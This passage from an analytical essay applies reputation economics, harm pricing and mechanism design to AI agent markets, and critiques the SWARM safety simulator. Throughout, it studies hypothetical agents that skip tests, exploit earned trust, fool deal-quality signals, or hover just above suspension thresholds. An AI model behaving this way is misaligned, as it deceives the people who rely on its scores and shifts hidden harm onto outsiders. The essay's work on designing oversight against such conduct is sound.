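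Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard work gives a good result 90% of the time and shirking 30%, and that buyers think an ordinary seller shirks on one job in a hundred. A single bad result then lowers their belief that the seller is committed only from 50% to 48.5%. If the seller is ordinary and shirks at that rate, the typical belief takes roughly 23,000 jobs to fall from 50% to 1%. If the rate is five in a hundred instead, it takes about 1,000 jobs.

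The theorem assumes that buyers see only noisy results of the seller's effort and that the seller's type never changes. If buyers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of that could sustain a reputation for ever. Cripps and colleagues read their result as a reason to build models in which something keeps renewing the uncertainty about the seller, such as a chance that the seller's type changes. An operator that can replace an agent's model without notice creates this kind of uncertainty, and the possibility of such a change is also the usual reason for letting scores fade. The theorem shows that perfect memory of noisy results is not enough to sustain good conduct, but it does not show that forgetting sustains it.

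Reputation in this first model is public, because every buyer sees the same record. The three economists' sequel, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), extends the result to reputations held as private beliefs, which are closer to what computer scientists call trust.

### Short records and coarse ratings

*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market in which each new buyer sees only the seller's last few dealings. A buyer who finds an abuse in that record knows that the seller is an opportunist, yet may still trust it. A seller that has almost cleaned its record has a reason to finish, because it can gain more by exploiting a clean one. Trust therefore rises as the abuse gets older. Liu and Skrzypacz call these episodes reputation bubbles. Informed buyers benefit from the bubbles and help them grow, while the loss falls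 on a later buyer who sees a clean record and cannot tell an opportunist from an honest seller.

The buyers in this model see past conduct as soon as it happens. Late harm would make such cycles more profitable. Suppose a record covers the last 100 steps, and a seller with one job per step cheats whenever its record looks clean and behaves well otherwise. If harm is visible at once, the seller cheats on one job in 101. If harm takes 50 steps to appear and the record dates it by when the seller cheated, the seller can cheat 51 times before the first mark shows, then needs 100 steps to clear all the marks, so it cheats on 51 of every 151 jobs, about a third. If the record instead dates harm by when it appears, the marks stay visible for longer and the share falls to 51 in 201, about a quarter. If the record covers only 50 steps and dates harm by when the seller cheated, each job leaves the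 record before its harm appears, and the seller can cheat every time.

Limiting what buyers see can also help sustain a seller's reputation. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011), a central mechanism observes every past signal about the seller, but buyers see only its public announcement, such as a star rating. Hiding information this way cannot improve the possible payoffs if buyers are sure that the seller is an ordinary profit-maximiser. For the case where the seller might be committed to good conduct, Ekmekci constructs a rating system with finitely many grades that keeps the seller's payoff close to what such a commitment would earn, after every history.

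This result differs from the theorem on impermanent reputations because buyers learn less about the seller. A buyer with the full record eventually works out the seller's type. When buyers see only one of a few grades, sellers of both types keep passing through the same grades, so no grade ever reveals the type and the seller always has something to gain or lose. The result requires an honest mechanism that receives the signals soon enough, and buyers who cannot recover old signals from elsewhere. The mechanism cannot receive a signal about a fault that nobody has yet found.

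### Quality that reflects past effort

The sellers considered so far decide how to behave anew in each deal. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) model a firm whose effort has lasting effects. The firm's quality is either high or low, and it can change only when a random shock arrives. It then becomes high if the firm is investing at that moment and low if it is not. Customers cannot directly see investment or quality, and the firm's reputation is their belief that its quality is high.

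The chance that quality is high today is then a weighted average of past investment, with weights that fade exponentially. If shocks arrive with 2% probability per step, there is a 36% chance that today's quality dates from more than 50 steps ago. One principled way to choose a decay factor for prediction is to make old evidence lose weight as fast as old quality disappears.

The model's results depend on the kind of news customers get. In one case, they hear only of breakthroughs, which only high-quality firms produce. A breakthrough helps a firm most when its reputation is low, so that is when the firm has the strongest reason to invest. It invests until it is well regarded, then stops, and its reputation rises and falls without end. In the other case, customers hear only of breakdowns, which only low-quality firms suffer. A firm with a high reputation then has the most to lose, so it invests.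 A firm with a ruined reputation may stop investing, and because customers expect it to, its reputation never recovers.

Late faults correspond to breakdowns in the model. A record of failures alone could therefore keep respected agents careful while giving disgraced ones no reason to improve, which is an argument for also recording good work that has held up over time. However, the model assumes that each breakdown reflects the firm's quality at the moment it occurs. A fault that surfaces at step 50 reflects quality at delivery, so customers would have to allow for any shock since then.

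### Cooperation that survives a lag

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, study players who receive signals about what others did only after a random delay. They prove that versions of the folk theorem still hold. The folk theorem is the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on them. In one version, each signal is almost perfectly accurate if it arrives at all. In the other, signals are noisier and the players can talk to one another.

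Random lags are a problem because one player may have seen a signal that another has not, so they disagree about whether punishment is due. In Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers's proof, the players wait to respond until everyone has very probably received the relevant signals. They can do this by treating their dealings as several separate games played in turn. With 50 such games, the move at step 51 responds to what happened at step 1, the move at step 52 to step 2, and so on.

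Patience is the assumption that carries the result, and a simpler case shows how much of it a long delay requires. Let an agent earn 1 per job from a client that will leave for good once it sees a failure. Skimping saves the agent an extra g on each job and always causes a failure, which the client sees D steps later. Let δ be the agent's discount factor, the value today of 1 due at the next step. An agent that starts to skimp can continue for D jobs before the client leaves, so it gains

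g(1 + δ + … + δ^(D−1)) = g(1 − δ^D)/(1 − δ),

and from step D on it loses earnings worth δ^D/(1 − δ). Honest work is the better choice only if

g ≤ δ^D/(1 − δ^D).

The table gives the largest saving per job that the threat of losing the client can outweigh.

| Discount factor | D = 1 | D = 10 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 49 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| δ = 0.99 | 99 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| δ = 0.999 | 999 | 99 | 19.5 |

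For any saving and any fixed delay, honesty is worthwhile if δ is close enough to 1, as the theorem would suggest. But at δ = 0.98 with a delay of 50 steps, an agent profits from skimping whenever it saves more than 57% of its normal earnings on the job.

Making the agents faster does not solve this problem. If they do twice as many jobs a day and faults take the same number of days to appear, D doubles to 100. But the discount factor per step rises to the square root of 0.98, so δ^D stays the same. Only more patient operators or earlier discovery of faults would help.

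### When it helps to release results later

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes the effects of three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before the partners receive accumulated information. When partners can observe each other perfectly, all three have the same effect. When they observe only noisy results, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes always make less possible if the interest rate is already low.

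Punishing partners on noisy evidence lowers payoffs even when everyone works. Suppose two partners each earn 1 per step while both work, and a partner that shirks gains an extra 0.2. A bad result occurs half the time when both work and three quarters of the time when one shirks. To deter shirking, the partners must sometimes respond to a bad result by ending their cooperation and earning nothing afterwards. Since bad results also follow honest work, this sometimes ends a partnership in which nobody shirked. If the partners see each result immediately, the best average payoff this kind of threat can achieve is 1 − 0.2/(1.5 − 1) = 0.6, where 1.5 is the ratio of the two probabilities of a bad result (0.75/0.5).

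Now let a third party hold back the results and release them in batches of T. The partners consider punishment only if every result in the batch is bad. Honest partners rarely see this happen, but either partner's shirking on any one step makes it 1.5 times as likely. As the partners do not know how the batch is going, the same threat deters shirking on all T steps. The average payoff rises to

1 − 0.4 × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ^T),

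which is 0.92 for batches of five at δ = 0.99. The method has a limit. With batches of eight, a fully bad batch is so rare that even certain punishment no longer deters shirking at this discount factor.

The proof offers only limited support for late feedback. In the partnership, somebody has all the results on time and chooses to withhold them, whereas nobody could have seen the date script's failure at step 10. Nobody in the partnership needs the results for any other purpose either. In a market, clients would keep hiring a faulty agent while they waited for the batch, and harm that spreads would keep growing. A designer can still judge several noisy results together before imposing a sanction, without hiding evidence of serious damage.

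### Judging a scoring rule by the conduct it induces

These models are much simpler than the scoring rules that computer scientists build. Hazard and Singh (2013), in *Macau*, give a way to test the actual rules against a strategic agent that maximises its own gain. They work out what the agent would do at each level of reputation and what its reputation would be afterwards. Repeating this step shows where the reputation settles. A level at which it would stay is called a fixed point.

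The name Macau comes from four criteria:

- monotonicity: agents that are better to deal with end up with higher reputations
- accuracy: a wrong reputation moves quickly towards the right one
- convergence: reputation settles at its fixed point, and does so fast
- unambiguity: each type of agent has exactly one fixed point, whatever raters believed at first

Hazard and Singh measure convergence by the slope at the fixed point, which is the share of a small error that remains after one more interaction. Removing 95% of an error takes 29 interactions with a slope of 0.9 and two with a slope of 0.1. They measure accuracy by the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their test case is an exchange of favours, in which the agent decides whether to accept a loss to benefit the other side. The table gives approximate averages for five of the cases they tested.

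| Scoring rule | One fixed point | Better agents score higher | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, price proportional to score | yes | no, all end up alike | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Beta, price rises faster than score | yes | yes | 0 or 0.9 | 0.4 |
| TRAVOS | yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Certainty, a beta variant that allows for doubt | no | no | – | – |
| Estimating the agent's discount factor | yes | yes | under 0.1 | 0.02 |

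When prices rose in proportion to the beta score, no agent did any favours. Each one used up its initial reputation, and all scores fell towards the minimum. When prices rose more steeply, the best strategy was to build up a reputation, exploit it, and repeat. This beta model had no decay, so the cycle does not depend on forgetting.

The methods that did best estimate how patient an agent is and use that estimate as its reputation. Hazard and Singh had published one of these methods, so an independent test would be useful. Their results are also calculations for chosen settings, not proofs. The main limit for studying late harm is the planning horizon. They generally used discount factors of up to 0.8 and let agents plan far enough ahead to cover 95% of the value of the future, which at 0.8 means 14 decisions. Each rating also comes immediately after the act. A rule could therefore meet all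 four criteria in this test and still fail on a fault that takes 50 steps to appear.

### What cascades change

In nearly all these models, the harm falls on the trading partner. In Cripps and colleagues' example, the public signal carries exactly the same information as the buyer's own payoff. If the coding agent's client is equally likely to see good results whether or not the script will later harm the billing firm, no threat based on those results can deter the agent from being careless towards outsiders. In the reputation lag model, news of a cheat starts with the user who was cheated, so no message is sent when an outsider suffers a loss.

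The players in the proofs also know the payoffs, so each can compare the gain from a lapse with the loss that follows, and their strategies rely on that comparison. In a cascade, the loss depends on the branching ratio, which an operator with a short record may badly misjudge. The models could allow for uncertain payoffs if the players knew the odds, but in this case they don't.

Most of the proofs also assume that an agent keeps its identity long enough to bear the consequences of its actions. Suppose the operator with δ = 0.98 also expects a 2% chance per step of abandoning the agent's name without penalty. The operator then discounts future losses under that name by a factor of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, per step. With a delay of 50 steps, the threat of losing the client can outweigh a saving of at most about 0.15, down from 0.57.

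*Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) proposes discouraging agents from changing names by including an agent's time in the market in its trust score. If two equally trusted sellers both behave well, the one with the longer history gains more trust. A seller that returned under a new name would lose this advantage. But honest newcomers would start at the same disadvantage, and an established seller also loses less trust when it cheats, which would help an attacker that behaved well for a long time first.

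Even when an operator has a lasting name and payoffs are known, lost business can cost it no more than the value of its future trade. Suppose an operator earns 1 per step and discounts at 0.98 per step. Its future trade is worth 50 to it when a fault comes to light, but only about 18 when it decides, 50 steps earlier, whether to pay for tests. If one job in ten contains such a fault, tests that prevent it save the operator at most 1.8. If the tests cost 3, the operator does better to skip them, even if the fault would cost other firms 500. Discounted at the operator's own rate, the expected harm to them is about 18, six times the cost of the tests. A harsher score would not change the operator's decision, because clients have no more business to withdraw.

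## The theory of pricing harm that persists and spreads

A bad score can cost the operator in the last example at most its future trade, but a charge can be larger. If the operator must pay for the whole loss of 500 when the fault surfaces, it bears the expected harm of 18 when it decides whether to test, so the tests are the cheaper option at 3. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

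Charging the operator for only a share ρ of the harm would also work here if ρ exceeds about a sixth. If the tests cost 10, ρ would have to exceed 0.55. A designer who charges for only part of the harm therefore has to know roughly what prevention costs, while a full charge leaves the operator to weigh that cost against the harm.

McKitrick (2024), in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, states the classical rule that a polluting firm pays, for each unit it emits, the damage done by one more unit. That damage is measured at the emissions level where preventing the unit would cost as much as the damage it does. McKitrick also cites Sandmo's 1975 finding that a state should adjust this rate for what its tax system costs society. If a unit does damage over many time steps, the charge has to cover the damage from all of them.

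### The charge for one lasting unit

Let S be a stock of harm, such as the number of bad records in the shared database. Each unit costs other agents d per step. A share κ of the stock heals at each step, and e new units created in one step join the stock in the next:

S(t+1) = (1 − κ)S(t) + e(t).

One extra unit created now costs others d after one step, (1 − κ)d after two, (1 − κ)²d after three, and so on. With a discount factor δ per step, the total in today's terms is

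δd + δ²(1 − κ)d + δ³(1 − κ)²d + … = δd / (1 − δ(1 − κ)).

For δ = 0.95 and κ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975 and the charge is about 9.7d. A regulator that charged for only one step's damage would set the price roughly ten times too low. Slower repair raises the charge to 13.8d at κ = 0.02, and to 19d if the damage is never repaired.

The lecture notes *Regulation Over Time* derive the same sum for pollutants that accumulate. In their model, damage begins in the period of the emission, so the leading δ disappears and the charge would be 10.3d. The notes also let the damage from an extra unit depend on the current size of the stock. The regulator must then forecast the whole future path of S, whereas with a constant d it doesn't need to know how many bad records already exist.

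A delay before the damage starts lowers the right charge at the time of the act. If the unit appears D steps after the act, the sum is multiplied by a further δ^(D−1). For D = 50 and the same δ and κ, the charge is 0.79d. A regulator that instead charges when the unit appears should charge 10.3d, which has the same present value.

### When each unit creates more

Suppose each bad record also leads other agents to write b new bad records per step, on average. The stock then changes by a factor of 1 − κ + b per step, and the charge becomes

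δd / (1 − δ(1 − κ + b)).

A unit stays in the stock for 1/κ steps on average (20 here), so it directly creates b/κ further units over its life, which is the branching ratio m.

| New units per unit per step (b) | Branching ratio (b/κ) | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.7d |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 16d |
| 0.05 | 1 | 19d |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 44d |
| 0.10 | 2 | 380d |
| above 0.103 | above 2.05 | no finite charge |

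The charge can stay finite even when the branching ratio exceeds 1. At b = 0.08 the stock grows by 3% a step indefinitely, but discounting shrinks future losses faster than that. The sum converges as long as b is below κ + 1/δ − 1, or about 0.103. When the branching ratio is between 1 and 2.05, the charge depends almost entirely on the discount factor, and small errors in b can change it greatly. If b is estimated at 0.08 but is really 0.10, the charge is almost nine times too low.

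The charge becomes infinite only because the model is linear. In a database of 10,000 records, the loss would be 190,000d if every record went bad at the next step and stayed bad, so the true charge could not exceed that. But a charge near that amount would still amount to a ban, and a regulator who suspects that b is above the threshold would do better to forbid the act or contain the spread than to refine the price.

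### Asking the affected agents

The formula assumes that d is known. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules that lead self-interested agents to reveal such private information. Its best-known tool for this is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Every agent reports how much it values each possible decision, the mechanism selects the decision with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others.

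Suppose deploying the date script is worth 5 to the coding agent and 3 to its client, while the billing firm loses 6. The total is +2, so the mechanism approves the script. Without the coding agent, the total would be 3 − 6 = −3, and the mechanism would reject it. The coding agent's participation therefore leaves the other two worse off by 3, so it pays 3. If the billing firm's loss were 9, the total would be −1 and the mechanism would block the script. The coding agent could get it approved by claiming a value of 7, but would then pay 6 for something worth 5 to it.

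*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) builds these payments into a very general model of learning agents. The next observations and rewards can depend on the entire history of everyone's actions, so a wrong date at step 50 can depend on a script delivered at step 0. Many other models assume that the current state contains all relevant information. This model also lets agents use different learning methods and look ahead by different numbers of steps.

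At every step, each agent submits a value for every possible joint action, and the VCG mechanism selects the joint action and sets the payments. Ng and colleagues define the value an agent should submit as its expected future rewards minus its expected future payments, up to its planning horizon. They calculate this value backwards from the last step.

One of their examples shows an agent paying for a loss that comes later. A factory can make one unit in each of two steps. Two agents, who value a unit at 100 and 80, are there from the start, and a third, who values it at 60, arrives at the second step. The first two get the units, in either order, and each pays 60. The agent served first pays immediately, before the agent it displaces has arrived. It is charged because taking the first unit leaves the other early agent to compete with the newcomer for the second.

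Ng and colleagues prove that, under this protocol, an agent does best by reporting its true values if all others do the same, and that no agent is worse off for taking part. Both results assume that every agent fully knows how the environment behaves, and Ng and colleagues call their assumptions "extreme". They also survey algorithms that learn approximate values from data, but warn that truthful reporting may be harder to secure when agents are still learning what outcomes are worth to them.

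The second result also requires that no agent assigns a negative value to any joint action, and this condition fails when an action harms an outsider. A designer can restore it by measuring the billing firm's values from a lower zero, but the firm still gets no compensation for its loss of 6, because the payments go to the mechanism. The firm may even have to pay: if its loss is 9 and its report blocks the script, the other two agents lose 8 between them, so the rule charges the firm 8. VCG charges any agent that changes the decision, whether that agent causes the harm or suffers it, while a Pigouvian tax would charge only the coding agent, which causes it.

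The payment also depends on the victim's foresight. Ng and colleagues describe a treasure 100 steps down a tunnel, which is worth nothing to an agent that can see only 50 steps ahead. By the same logic, a billing agent that plans 49 steps ahead would report no loss from a script that fails at step 50, so the coding agent would pay nothing.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

An earlier proposal, *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010), gives stronger guarantees in a narrower setting. Agents receive new private information at every step and share one discount factor. Each agent pays what the others lose in the current step because of its influence on the decision, plus the discounted reduction in what they could gain afterwards. In the stock model, the second part of this payment for one extra unit is δd/(1 − δ(1 − κ)), the same as the Pigouvian charge.

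They illustrate the payment with a facility that can complete one task per step. Suppose three agents have tasks worth 10, 8 and 5, and δ = 0.95. A one-off auction would charge the first agent 8, the value of the task it displaces. But here the first agent only delays the other tasks by one step. The delay reduces the value of the second task by 0.4 and the third by about 0.24, so the dynamic payment is about 0.64.

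Bergemann and Välimäki prove that telling the truth is an agent's best response after every history, whatever the others' current information, as long as the others are truthful too. Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over what the agents don't know. To calculate an agent's payment, Ng and colleagues leave the agent out of the current step, while Bergemann and Välimäki's pivot mechanism leaves it out of that step and every later one. Ng and colleagues think their version suits long-lived agents that take part in only some tasks.

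The pivot mechanism assumes that one agent's private information does not affect what a decision is worth to another. A hidden weakness in the coding agent breaks this assumption, because the billing firm's expected loss depends on something only the coding agent or its operator may know. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) cites a proof by Jehiel and Moldovanu that, when values are interdependent in this way, no single-stage mechanism can guarantee both truthful reports and efficient decisions. Mezzetti avoids this problem by adding a second stage, in which agents report what they actually gained or lost. The second stage would have to wait until step 50 for a late fault.

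A smaller difficulty is that the payments can add up to a deficit. This never happens in Bergemann and Välimäki's model, but *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) shows that it can when a buyer and seller trade. If a buyer values a job at 10 and it costs the seller 6, the buyer pays 6, the seller receives 10, and the platform must cover the remaining 4. The paper suggests charging participation fees. Athey and Segal designed an alternative in which payments balance in every period, according to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

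### Who estimates the harm

Someone has to set a price on harm that has not happened yet. Ng and colleagues point out that a central authority can do this only if it knows the price of the harm fairly accurately and can collect the charge. They prefer a market in permits, where the authority fixes the total amount of harm and the agents' bids set the price. By contrast, *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium* (Golosov, Hassler and colleagues, 2014) argues that, for climate change, a tax requires less information than a cap. To choose the right cap, a government must forecast technology, energy sources and population growth, whereas the paper's tax formula needs only a discount rate, the expected damage and the rate at which carbon leaves the atmosphere.

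A simulation by Ng and colleagues also shows that a permit price can be a poor measure of harm. Two oil refineries emit about 303,000 tons of greenhouse gas a day if emissions are free, and about 29,000 if they pay $190 a ton, the assumed cost of the damage. Emissions were then capped at 15,000 tons, and two learning agents bid for the permits. When each agent was rewarded for its own profit, the average price settled near $100. When they were rewarded for their joint profit, the agents drove the price to zero without exchanging any messages. This collusion reduced the permit seller's revenue but didn't increase pollution, because the cap still limited emissions. But a designer who used the permit price as an estimate of d would have concluded that pollution was harmless.

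A third possibility is to learn the right payments by trial. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, a single-author preprint, models a principal (such as an insurer) whose results depend on an agent's actions. The principal experiments to find which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Helou shows that the average shortfall in welfare shrinks towards zero over many episodes, given some conditions on how the agent learns. However, the payments are rewards for good actions, not charges. The principal also bears the harm itself, and every episode has a fixed length, so the estimate leaves out any harm that appears after the episode ends. Trial and error is also a poor way to price a rare fault that could cost 500.

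All these methods work only where somebody can enforce them. Ng and colleagues know of no fundamental way to impose their payments on powerful agents outside purpose-built platforms. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss how to build such markets for AI agents, but unless the current course changes, they expect an agent economy to emerge by accident and be closely tied to the human one. A platform could then charge for wrong dates in its own database but not for the same dates in a customer's accounts.

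### Whose discount rate counts

The optimal carbon tax depends heavily on the discount rate. Golosov and colleagues calculate a tax of $57 a ton at a discount rate of 1.5% a year and $500 at 0.1%. The gap is this large partly because much of the carbon stays in the air for thousands of years, so distant losses make up a large share of the total. The tax depends even more on how severe climate damage proves to be. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it is $25.30 if the damage is moderate and $489 if it is catastrophic.

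The charge for harm that heals faster is less sensitive to the discount rate. With κ = 0.05, the charge for one unit of harm rises from 9.7d at δ = 0.95 to 16.6d at δ = 0.99, and it can never exceed 20d, however close δ is to 1. A long delay makes the charge more sensitive again. If the unit of harm appears only after 50 steps, the charge at the time of the act is 0.79d at δ = 0.95 and 10.2d at δ = 0.99, about 13 times as much.

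An operator may also discount more heavily than society does. Suppose society uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the operator uses 0.95, and the charge is due 50 steps after the act. The charge would have to be about eight times the harm to have the intended effect on the operator's decision, since (0.99/0.95)^50 is 7.9. Collecting a forecast charge at the time of the act avoids this multiplier but requires an accurate forecast.

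Bergemann and Välimäki avoid the disagreement by giving every agent the same discount factor. Without that assumption, a result cited by Ng and colleagues suggests that efficiency alone is a poor guide. If agents with different discount factors reject any plan that could be improved for all of them, they end up with the plan that the most patient agent prefers. Ng and colleagues call that agent a "dictator" and leave the problem to future work.

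### Agents that have left or cannot pay

A charge due at step 50 deters only an agent that will still exist and have money then. Bergemann and Välimäki show that their mechanism cannot simply postpone payments, because lower payments now would let an agent that expects to leave soon influence a decision while paying less than the loss it causes the others. Their agents pay at the time of the decision, so an agent that leaves has already paid for the loss that the others foresaw, but not for a fault that nobody foresaw. Their model also does not cover skipped tests, because its agents can hide information but not careless work.

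A deposit secures the money in advance, since the operator hands over a sum before the job and gets it back if no harm surfaces by a set date. Escrow places that sum, or the client's fee, with a third party so that neither side can take it early. Holding back the fee alone is rarely enough, because a job with a low fee can do great harm.

Take the same tests, which cost 3 and prevent a fault that would otherwise occur in one job in ten, and an operator that discounts by 0.98 and will vanish once a fault surfaces. It has no other trade to lose. Skipping the tests costs it the deposit B with probability 0.1 after 50 steps, so the deposit deters it only if

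0.1 × 0.98^50 × B > 3,

which requires B to exceed 82. If the operator would also lose future trade worth 50, a deposit of 33 is enough.

Without interest, locking up 82 for 50 steps costs an honest operator the equivalent of 52 today, far more than the tests cost. If the escrow account pays interest at the operator's own discount rate, about 2% a step, an initial deposit of just over 30 grows to the required 82 by step 50, and an honest operator loses nothing. Few accounts would pay interest as high as an impatient operator's discount rate, so in practice some of the cost would remain.

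The holding period is simple to set when every fault surfaces at step 50. Suppose instead that 2% of the remaining hidden faults surface at each step, which also gives an average of 50 steps. The table shows the smallest deposit, without interest, that deters the operator.

| Steps held | Faults that surface in time | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 182 |
| 50 | 64% | 70 |
| 150 | 95% | 61 |

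Holding the deposit beyond 50 steps adds little deterrence, because the operator hardly cares about losses that far in the future. The longer hold matters much more to the victims, since a third of the faults surface between steps 50 and 150.

If every fault surfaces after exactly 50 steps, an operator that does one job per step and makes a separate deposit for each would have 50 deposits outstanding, or about 4,100 in total. A single deposit covering all its jobs can be much smaller. An operator that skips every test until the first fault surfaces saves about 104 in present value but will eventually lose the deposit. A shared deposit of 336 is enough to make this unprofitable. If the deposit earns no interest, holding it costs an honest operator about 6.7 per job, on top of 3 for the tests, to avoid expected harm worth 18.

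But a deposit of 336 would not cover the victims' losses if the operator skipped the tests anyway. When the first fault surfaced, about five more on average would be hidden in later jobs, and the total harm would be close to 3,000. A victim can also be paid only if someone traces the harm to one of the operator's jobs before the operator gets the deposit back.

If an owner is liable for what its agents do, harmed parties can recover more than the deposit. The owner still owes the debt after discarding an agent's name, and a large firm can pay 500 without anyone locking up capital in advance. This depends on a reliable link between each agent and its owner, and on law that Hammond and colleagues described as unclear. An owner can also put each agent in a separate company with almost no assets. A claimant could then recover only what that company holds when the claim arrives, so a platform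 would still need a deposit.

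## Simulations that charge agents for harm and let reputation fade

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint by Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), tested charges for harm and fading reputations in SWARM, a simulator that Savitt wrote. In the main tests, the agents follow fixed scripts, so they cannot change their behaviour in response to a charge. Those tests can show how a rule changes which agents deal with one another, but not whether a penalty deters any of them.

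### How SWARM scores a deal

A run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps each. Agents propose deals to one another and accept or refuse them. Nobody in the simulation can observe whether a deal was really good, so SWARM estimates p, the probability that it was, from four signals:

- progress on the task, with a weight of 0.4
- how often an agent had to redo the work, 0.2
- rejections by a verifier and flags for misused tools, 0.2
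- the change in the other side's engagement, 0.2

Each signal lies between −1 and 1, and so does their weighted sum v. The estimate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), which gives 0.88 for a deal with perfect signals and 0.12 for the worst possible deal.

The scripts determine what signals each type of agent produces.

| Type | Script |
|---|---|
| Honest | good progress (0.8 on average), almost no rework |
| Opportunistic | uneven progress (0.4 on average), about one round of rework per deal |
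| Deceptive | almost no progress, but high engagement and little visible rework |
| Adversarial | negative progress and many rejections, to cause as much harm as possible |
| Adaptive adversarial | the same, with a short spell of good work after each suspension |
| Cautious | deals only with agents whose history is clean |
| Threshold dancer | keeps its p just above the level at which SWARM would suspend it |

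The estimate does not separate these types well. An honest deal with progress of 0.8, no rework, no rejections and unchanged engagement has p = 0.81. A deceptive deal with no progress, but full engagement and no rework or rejections, has p = 0.77. An opportunistic deal with progress of 0.4, one round of rework and unchanged engagement has a lower p, 0.64, even though it involved some real work.

SWARM calculates the expected harm to others as (1 − p)h, where h is the size of the harm a bad deal does, set to 2 in the baseline. Because this calculation uses the estimate p, an agent that fools the signals also lowers the harm that the simulation counts. The date script passed every test and pleased its client, so SWARM would give it a p of about 0.88 and an expected harm of about 0.24, regardless of what happened to the shared database at step 50.

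Each side of a deal then receives

payoff = half the surplus − payments and penalties − ρ(1 − p)h + w × r.

The surplus is 2p − (1 − p) in the baseline, because a good deal creates 2 and a bad one destroys 1. The third term charges the agent a share ρ of the harm. The last term adds the agent's reputation r, multiplied by a weight w, so the agent gains directly from being well regarded. The main measure of safety is toxicity, the average of 1 − p over all accepted deals.

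Aiersilan and Savitt say that nobody has calibrated p against human judgements of real deals. They checked whether their results depend on the weights of the four signals and found that the ranking of agents was stable. But in that check they report an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents at the default weights, and their formula cannot produce a value below 0.119. Either they used a different formula for the check or some of its figures are wrong.

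### The decay test

At the end of each epoch, SWARM multiplies every agent's reputation by λ. Aiersilan and Savitt tried five values of λ in what appears to be their strict-governance scenario, which has three honest agents, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial. Taxes, audits and suspensions were also in force. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds.

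| λ | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.303 ± 0.008 | 108.2 ± 10.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.302 ± 0.010 | 107.7 ± 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.299 ± 0.010 | 109.5 ± 11.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.295 ± 0.004 | 114.2 ± 5.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.292 ± 0.004 | 117.7 ± 5.4 |

The setting with no decay (λ = 1) did best on both measures, but the differences are small and the spreads overlap. If the runs are treated as independent, the gap in welfare between λ = 0.70 and λ = 1 is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance with five runs per setting. The gap in toxicity is about 2.5 standard errors, which is borderline. Every setting used the same five seeds, so comparing the runs seed by seed might give a clearer answer than comparing averages.

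Some of the rise in welfare may also come from how payoffs are calculated. Every payoff includes reputation, and an agent that gains one point of reputation per epoch ends the run with 20 points if reputation doesn't fade, but only 3.3 at λ = 0.70. If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, it can rise with λ even if no agent changes its behaviour. Toxicity doesn't include reputation, so this can't explain its fall.

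Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that decay demotivates cooperative agents that rely on trust they have built up. That could happen in a real market, but these agents are scripted and can't be demotivated. A likelier cause is that decay makes agents harder to tell apart. If one agent gains a point per epoch and another loses one, their reputations after 20 epochs differ by 40 points without decay and by 6.7 at λ = 0.70. The smaller gap would make it harder for agents that choose partners by reputation to avoid bad ones, though the test did not isolate this effect.

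The result is weak evidence about agents that change, because most of the scripts behave the same way from the first epoch to the last. ElSalamouny and colleagues had already found that the best λ for agents whose behaviour stays the same is close to 1. A test with agents that improved, or with operators who replaced the underlying model halfway through, might have given the opposite result.

### Forgiveness for waiting

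Aiersilan and Savitt justify decay as a way to stop agents from relying on past good conduct, but multiplying by λ also moves bad reputations towards zero. At λ = 0.70, an agent with a reputation of −10 that does nothing for three epochs ends up at −3.4. Its bad reputation halves about every two epochs, or 29 steps, even though it has made no good deals.

The beta system makes a bad reputation harder to lose if it fades its totals only when a new outcome arrives, because an agent must then complete more jobs before an old failure loses weight. SWARM fades reputation at the end of every epoch, even for suspended agents. At λ = 0.70, an agent suspended for two epochs returns with about half of its bad reputation gone.

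The software page for SWARM summarises the effect of decay as "Punish bad actors, erode honest standing". Decay does punish an agent that builds up a good reputation and then exploits it, because it shrinks the trust the agent can draw on. But it helps an agent that already has a bad reputation, because that reputation fades too. A designer could avoid this by making positive reputations fade faster than negative ones, but all five settings treated the two alike.

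### The charging test

Aiersilan and Savitt also raised ρ from 0 to 1.

| ρ | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.315 | −67.5 |

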